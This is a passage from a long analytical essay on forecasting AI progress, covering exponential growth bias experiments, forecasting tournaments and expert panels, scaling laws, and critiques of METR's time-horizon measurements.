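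The third study separated the effect of working through the growth from the effect of having the information. Everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days later. The treatment group worked up to day 15 in three-day steps, while the control group answered at once. The treatment group's final estimates were 173% higher, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024). Since both groups had the same information, working through the growth must have made the difference.

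Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with 124 German students in November 2020 and found a similar effect on estimates, at 142%. Students who had worked in steps were more supportive of limits on social contact (P = 0.037), but their support for masks, closing restaurants and part-remote schooling did not differ significantly from that of other students. With four independent measures, chance alone would produce at least one result below the usual 5% threshold about 19% of the time. They also re-examined the American data and suspected that 10–15% of those participants had clicked at random or not read the questions properly, which would have pushed the estimates up. There is therefore good evidence that stepwise estimates reduce the bias, but only moderate evidence that they increase support for policy.

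Four years later, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a similar experiment on AI. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted advances in machine learning and robotics that could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. These forecasts differed only in whether they said this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

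Participants then estimated when automation would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated how worried they were about losing work and how much they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income, limits on automation and more money for AI research.

In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three groups that read a forecast were, taken together, modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. According to the abstract, an earlier date generally didn't raise concern more than a later one, and no date changed people's views on policy. Only the forecast for 2060, the latest date, significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than a warning about 2026.

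That last result needs care, because the effect of the 2060 forecast could be statistically significant and that of the 2026 forecast not, even if the two effects were nearly the same size. The overall null result is more informative. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 610 people, enough to usually detect a difference of around a sixth of a standard deviation between two groups. The experiment could easily have missed a tiny effect of the date, but probably not a large one.

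One reason a forecast moved opinion on the virus but not on AI is that the participants did different things. Lammers and colleagues had people work out a large number from facts they already accepted, whereas Menon and Zhang gave them a conclusion and attributed it to experts. A reader can dismiss an expert's date more easily than their own arithmetic. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts.

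The policies also differed. Distancing slows the growth that participants had just calculated, and in March 2020 the threat was already in the news every day. Retraining and a basic income don't slow AI down, and people can expect automation soon but still consider both a waste of money. In a Chicago Fed working paper, Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast it was coming. If the public thinks the same way, changing only the forecast date should have little effect on support for these policies.

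Other experiments suggest that opinions about automation can change, though worry and policy views don't always change together. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that most of their respondents in the United States and Germany saw digital technology as a major threat to employment, and that giving people scientific findings on its likely effects reduced their concern. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. This did not make them feel more at risk, but it increased their support for progressive social policy. A forecast may therefore be a poor way to change people's minds about policy, even when it is correct and they believe it.

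### From students to scientists and officials

Most of these participants were students or paid online volunteers, so it's uncertain how well the results apply to the people who write official assessments.

Education alone doesn't seem to remove exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review, reports that researchers have found the bias even in people with advanced training in mathematics. Wagenaar and Sagaria found no benefit from mathematical sophistication, but Ciccione and colleagues found less bias among people who knew more mathematics. The disagreement may come from how each team measured mathematical knowledge, often by asking participants to rate themselves.

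Scientists and officials can also use calculators, which the Swiss students had agreed not to do, so the IEA didn't have to guess what 30% annual growth would produce. If the bias affects professionals at all, it probably does so when they choose an assumption or when they decide that a calculated result looks too high to be right. Arrhenius, Callendar and Plass all assumed constant emissions, but they may have done so because they underestimated growth or because they wanted a simple calculation. Low expert forecasts of AI benchmarks are similarly ambiguous, since they can come from misreading a curve or from a considered belief that progress will slow. Professionals don't always err on the low side, as the US electricity forecasters showed when they relied on 7% growth for too long.

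The security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues are the most relevant sample because forecasting was part of their job, but in the experiment they were advising nobody and had no colleagues to persuade. A better test would give scientists from several fields the same series, with time and software, and vary only what they were told it measured. If physicists and economists treated it differently, that would be direct evidence of disciplinary habit. The closest comparison in the experiments here is between computer science students and language students.

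The results from lay people matter to officials because officials answer to voters. If people read that AI may take their jobs within two years and don't change their minds about retraining or a basic income, a government has little electoral reason to act on the forecast, even if its advisers believe it.

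## Surveys and tournaments: what experts expected of AI

Forecasting tournaments and expert panels can show whether professionals underestimate steep trends, as most of the students and volunteers in the experiments did.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. Some were specialists in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with very good records in earlier forecasting contests.

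By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that then occurred:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
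| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One unlikely result doesn't prove a forecast wrong, because things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Four unlikely results are stronger evidence of a mistake, but these four weren't independent. Better language models raised all of the scores at once, so the tournament is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 3-in-100,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Forecasters in a 2021 contest had already guessed too low on MATH and MMLU, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

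Participants also made cautious forecasts of spending. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI trends. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6–11% a year and experts by 6–20%, while Epoch's range was 34–91%. Over five years, spending would grow by a factor of 2.4 at the experts' highest rate and by a factor of 4 to 26 at Epoch's rates. Participants who argued for low figures wrote that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that the recent increases couldn't last.

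The same superforecasters expected too much of climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the domain experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

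These errors are evidence against the idea that forecasters generally resist rapid change. Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to optimism about their own fields. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

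The Institute also scored two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The questions suited simple rules, so this result is weaker support for extrapolation than it seems. Many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison also covers all 38 questions, so it can't show how well a trend line would have done on the four AI results alone. Accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with views about risks later in the century, so we can't use the scores to tell whose long-range forecasts to trust.

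### The monthly panel

In 2025 the Institute set up a standing panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from its 339 experts. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The experts also disagreed widely, so the panel's median shouldn't be read as a consensus.

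In the survey wave of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. It reached the 2030 forecast almost five years early. But the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five where the median expert expected about two for 2026. A note below the report adds that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

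The survey wave of April and May 2026 provided a better test. It covered the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and used the 80% time horizon, which is stricter than the usual 50% one. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Panelists forecast what it would be at the end of 2026 and in which year it would reach eight hours.

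A forecaster could have continued the trend from the same date using simple arithmetic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and mentions signs of acceleration. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the doubling time during 2025 alone at roughly 3.5 months. Both figures are for the 50% horizon, so applying them to the 80% horizon assumes that the two horizons grow at the same rate. With 8.4 months left in the year, the seven-month rate gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours.

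| Forecast from April–May 2026 | 80% horizon at end of 2026 | Reaches 8 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Median member of the public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 7.9 hours | January 2027 |

The median expert's forecast for the end of 2026 matched the slower extrapolation. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and only 18 minutes short of the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that more than seven months of the year remained. Records jump when companies release models, so one result can't show which rate was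 right, but this one made the experts' forecast look low.

In the eight-hour forecasts, the median expert expected the increase from 3.4 hours to 8, about one and a quarter doublings, to take three to four years. In effect, experts continued the old trend to the end of the year and then expected it to slow to a doubling every two and a half to three years, an extreme form of trend damping. The two medians may come from different people, though, and some panelists may have worried that METR would run out of tasks long enough to measure an eight-hour result.

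Extrapolated forecasts could also be too low. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd published figures for what AI would reach by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he judges those figures too low. He also compared other people's forecasts with 18 months of progress. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd took part in the debate he is assessing, but his finding that AI experts did better than superforecasters matches the 2022 tournament.

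Panel results can also be misread. One of the first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome, which is a different quantity. Someone sure that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid should answer 25%, even if they think rapid progress is impossible. After readers objected, the Institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

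Another wave included a question about when AI would match superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made superforecasters sound more "bullish" than the full report did. Five months later, the Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up.

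### What researchers believed about scaling

A forecaster who extends an AI trend usually assumes that developers will keep using more computing power and data, and that this will keep improving the models. In May and June 2022, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The survey included a strong version of the forecaster's assumption, that existing techniques, scaled up with resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field.

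Only 17% agreed, though respondents had guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues would. This was the survey's largest gap between actual and estimated agreement. Over 72% thought the field put too much emphasis on scale, and half thought some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning drawn from linguistic theory.

A scaling law relates a model's error to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Researchers can accept that relation and still doubt that lower error solves every problem, so the 17% is not the share who rejected scaling laws. In the same survey, 57% said recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

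Later progress doesn't settle the argument either. Todd attributes it to four things: training on more data and computing power, reinforcement learning (training by reward), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. A 2022 sceptic could say that only the first is the scaling they doubted, and an enthusiast could reply that the others were also known techniques that companies scaled up.

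Academics made up 73% of the respondents, and few of them could afford to train the largest models, which might have made them reluctant to believe that size was what mattered. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe. Both groups could read the same papers, so the gap is some evidence of local habits of thought. The evidence is limited because the 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and many had heard about the survey on Twitter.

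Misjudging colleagues' views matters for official assessments because the IPCC's confidence ratings depend partly on how far experts agree. If researchers can be wrong about the level of agreement in their own field by 30 percentage points, a committee that relies on its impression of the field could be too. The error doesn't always go the same way. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), AI research and policy experts estimated the chance of digital minds (computer systems with subjective experience) by 2040. They expected their group's median answer to be 32%, but it was 50%.

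Scepticism about scaling alone persisted after ChatGPT's release. In the survey for the 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The NLP survey asked about solving problems in one field, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether opinion changed.

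### Dates for human-level AI

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new.

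All three revisions brought the date closer, much as nearly all of the IEA's revisions to its renewables forecasts were upward. But three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, and the respondents differ from survey to survey. In the latest round, 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

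The wording of the question changed the estimates more than eight years of progress did. Researchers estimated that every task could be automated by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 56 years. Researchers who had worked out both dates from one measured trend would probably have noticed the conflict, which suggests that many of the answers are general impressions.

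The Institute's panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which required an AI system to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert's middle estimate for the date, if that happened, was 2050. Superforecasters, who had been more pessimistic about AI in 2022, said 2047.

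### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known forecasters made the opposite error and overestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools public predictions, also moved some of their AI forecasts to later dates.

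The group then moved its own dates slightly earlier again. Its original model had used METR's time horizons to estimate when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would value above all its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, used a changed method and more evidence. The earlier dates don't necessarily contradict the group's finding that its predictions had been too fast, since the 65% referred only to 2025.

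Optimists did much worse on a small scorecard of famous predictions, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026, it had settled five predictions, four of them as misses. These were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. The one success was the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

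Five predictions chosen because they drew attention can't establish how often company leaders are right. The scorecard also conflicts less with Todd's account than it seems to. Todd suggests that what leaders expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on a scorecard with fixed dates, but it may have been closer than a forecast that allowed ten years. None of the four missed predictions simply continued a measured series, so they are weak evidence against extrapolation in particular.

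### From test scores to effects

Underestimating benchmark scores does not necessarily mean underestimating AI's effects on jobs, growth or crime. Benchmarks measure performance on tasks that a computer can grade, and work that passes may still be unusable. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site cites a METR finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. When METR judged Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the maintainers' standard, the model's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8.

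Forecasters don't treat every high score as evidence of wider change. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters considered what would make them expect AI research to speed up threefold. Both groups said they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of roughly day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027. They would learn more if AI succeeded at open-ended projects lasting a month.

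The effects of AI also depend on what employers, customers and governments decide. The failed prediction about radiologists was about jobs, and better software for reading scans does not by itself make hospitals stop hiring doctors. Forecasters can therefore underestimate AI's capabilities and still overestimate its effects.

Experts still expected more harm if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them for separate forecasts under each scenario. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert expected the FBI to record $46 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The median probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. In the next wave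 of the survey, the Institute asked about benefits, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a possible ten-year rise in life expectancy if progress is rapid.

If experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress, they should shift towards their forecasts for rapid progress. That would raise the cybercrime forecast by about half, a modest change compared with their errors in forecasting some benchmarks. But the forecasts for rapid progress are untested, and experts who judge the pace correctly could still be wrong about its consequences.

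Experts have changed their views on AI's overall impact only slightly so far. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, where electricity scores about 8, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 nine months later. Superforecasters raised theirs nearly twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, but it is too early to know whether these shifts were too small.

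Such forecasts will be harder to score than tests. In the same survey as the cybercrime forecasts, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The FBI's cybercrime total for 2026 will provide a clearer early check. The median expert expected $25 billion if progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

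## Published criticism: how AI researchers received scaling laws and time horizons

AI researchers' published criticism explains why they doubted a trend, while surveys usually show only how many did. Most of this criticism concerns two extrapolations. One uses scaling laws to project that AI models' error will keep falling as computing power grows, and the other uses METR's time horizons to project that the tasks AI can complete will keep getting longer over the years.

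### Scaling laws

In its simplest form, a scaling law is a power law:

L = (C₀/C)^α

L is a language model's error in predicting the next word, C is the computing power used to train it, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to data. The formula has the same form as the experience curve, with error in place of unit cost and computing power in place of cumulative production.

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They found that error fell as a power law as they added training data in translation, speech recognition, image classification and language modelling. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for computing power was about 0.05,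 so ten times the computing power cuts the error by 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by 29%.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected part of this in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 1.69 is a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

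Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend extra computing power mainly on bigger models. With ten times the computing power, the model should be 5.5 times as big but train on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and data should each grow to about 3.2 times as much. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens and had needed about as much computing power. Their formula gives an error of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. The general trend had held, but for two years the advice based on it had been poor, partly because Kaplan's team hadn't adjusted one training setting to the length of each run.

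One early objection was that a model could get better at predicting words without becoming more useful. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from the form of text can't learn its meaning. Someone who rejected their argument could still object that scaling laws forecast a model's error in predicting text, which doesn't directly measure its usefulness.

Later models answered much of this objection, because lower error did bring useful abilities, but the scaling law did not predict which abilities would arrive or when. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also predicted the share of problems GPT-4 would solve on a subset of one programming test. Other abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues suggested in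 2023 that the scoring method often caused these jumps. If a problem takes ten steps and every step must be right, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%.

The other early objection was that data would run out and returns would diminish. Supporters had little basis for disputing diminishing returns, since the law itself implies them. On data, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they still expected a shortage, but moved the range to 2026–2032. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had meanwhile found that models learn nearly as much from text repeated up to four times as from new text.

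The objection about returns is harder to judge because, as Todd's list of causes shows, later gains didn't come from bigger training runs alone. The psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in 2022. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from May 2026, says the earlier essay was about the limits of pure scaling and credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters. That is a fair reading of the essay's narrow claim, but anyone who took the essay as a forecast that AI progress would stall was wrong.

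### How METR measures a time horizon

The first objection doesn't apply to time horizons, because they are based on tasks that people might want done. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which has five steps.

1. **Time people.** The original suite had 170 tasks, from spotting a shell script by its filename (3 seconds) to rewriting a trading program to run thirty times faster (8 hours). Skilled professionals in software, machine learning and security made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without usable timings, researchers estimated the length.
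2. **Test the models.** Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which gives the chance of success on a task of any length.
4. **Read off the 50% point.** The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. **Draw a trend line.** METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line.

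The curve in the third step is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6. The curve gives an 80% chance of success on a task of 1.2 hours and a 30% chance on one of 48 hours.

The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any single horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together.

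METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the larger task suite that METR adopted in January 2026. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous suite. METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

### The choice of window

The same page gives three doubling times, depending on the year the trend line starts: 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The last two also depend on the tasks used, and were 165 and 109 days on the old task suite.

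The choice matters a great deal even one year ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. With a doubling time of T days, the forecast for that date is 60 minutes × 2^(346/T):

| Models behind the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to early 2025, old suite | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
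| 2024 only, old suite | 143 days | 5.4 hours |
| 2023 to late 2025, new suite | 131 days | 6.2 hours |
| 2024 to late 2025, new suite | 89 days | 14.8 hours |
| METR's reading for Claude Opus 4.6 | | About 12 hours |

The 89-day rate came closest, but nobody could have used it in February 2025. METR published it only a week before Opus 4.6 appeared and had fitted it to models from the period in question. Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that o3 lay above the long-run trend line and that progress might have sped up. But even a forecaster who trusted their 143-day rate for 2024 models would have expected less than half of what METR later measured.

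The 12-hour reading is itself a revision. According to Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, METR first announced a horizon of more than 14 hours, which would have made the 89-day forecast look almost exact. Then METR found a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty meant to keep the fits stable had made every curve too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the correction, in early March, cut recent values by up to 20%. The same post tries other reasonable choices:

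| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only unpublished tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks and adjusted human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes surprisingly lowers its horizon. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

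Every figure in this table is above the 3.2 hours that the long-run trend predicted. These adjustments generally changed the early-2025 horizons much less, so the starting point can stay at roughly 60 minutes. From there, the horizon doubled about every 97 days during the year using METR's main figure, or every 143 days using the lowest one. This is fairly good evidence that the horizon grew faster in 2025 than the long-run trend, but much weaker evidence for any particular rate, because it comes from only two models.

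The choice of window also changes the forecast. Starting from 12 hours, a time horizon that doubles every 89 days reaches a working month of 167 hours in January 2027, while one that doubles every 207 days reaches it in April 2028.

### Objections to the evidence

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes the fullest case against the measurements and concludes that the graph cannot be salvaged. One of Witkin's objections is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, the model works alone, the environment changes only when the model acts, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. METR itself had rated its longer tasks for "messiness", and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of those tasks.

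Kwa and colleagues defend the trend well by showing that performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks. But even the messier tasks come from the same suite, so this result can't show how models perform in a real job. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon dropped sharply when METR applied software maintainers' standard, which suggests that the measured horizons are far too high for work that must be ready to use.

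Data from inside AI companies now provide a better test. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, reports how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

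In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks are badly misleading. After allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, he estimates the 80% horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected.

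Naam is right about the level, but his conclusion about growth depends on the success rate he chose. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two bands of task length gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is well within the range of METR's trends. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because each curve has only two data points and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data. If it is right, agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones.

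Witkin's other main complaint is about the human times. METR found most of the people it timed through its employees' professional networks, and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50–100 an hour plus bonuses, so a slow worker could earn more. When METR tried tasks from its own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. METR's published error bars also treat the human times as exact.

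How much this matters depends on whether the recorded times are all wrong by the same factor. If experts would need a tenth of the recorded time for every task, all the horizons fall tenfold and the doubling time stays the same. A forecaster using the seven-month rate would then expect any given horizon about two years later. Witkin argues that the error is probably uneven, because expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose experts need a tenth of the recorded time for a 12-hour task but the full time for a one-minute task. The rise from one minute to 12 hours then becomes a rise from one minute to 72 minutes, which is 6.2 doublings instead of the 9.5 METR counts. The doubling time would be about 54% longer, which is a serious error, but growth would still be exponential.

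In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were less robust, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which suggests that METR's human times are too short in one respect. The analysis is recent, has a single pseudonymous author, and relies on code that an AI system wrote. It also couldn't check whether more skilled people did the harder tasks, an issue close to Witkin's point, because METR's public data don't include that information.

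Some of the tasks or their solutions were already public, so models might have seen them in training. METR checked by leaving out the public tasks, and most 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%. Nearly all of that fall came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, which may well be true, but a measure that falls by 40% when a few tasks are removed is fragile. *How to game the METR plot* had already pointed out that only 14 tasks in the original suite were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 stood. One of METR's researchers explained in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that good tasks are expensive, so the team made about as few as it could.

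### The 50% bar

Marcus objects that success half the time is a low standard. A programmer who checks everything can use an agent that fails half the time, but a bank can't let one handle its payments unsupervised.

Kwa and colleagues also computed 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at practically the same rate, every 204 days. In the original data, then, requiring a higher success rate delayed the forecast without changing the growth rate. The gap is wider for Opus 4.6, whose horizon is about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, though METR thinks its curve exaggerates such gaps. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

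The reply doesn't cover 99% reliability, which is closer to what many businesses need, and Marcus is right that the data for it don't exist. In January 2026 METR published a note on limitations by one of the study's main authors, who estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The whole suite has 228 tasks. The share of tasks with errors would also have to be below 1%, or even a perfect model would appear to fall short of 99%.

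The note also corrects overly optimistic readings of time horizons. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI system can work alone for 12 hours, or that a manager can hand it any task shorter than that. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that companies can automate, because the remaining failures may take people longer to find and fix.

### Beyond software

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to the graph's vertical axis, which measures tasks by how long they take people. How long a person takes to count the words in a passage depends mostly on the length of the passage, so they think one reasonable set of tasks could give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another could give it 20 minutes. They also criticize people on social media for applying a result about software to thinking in general.

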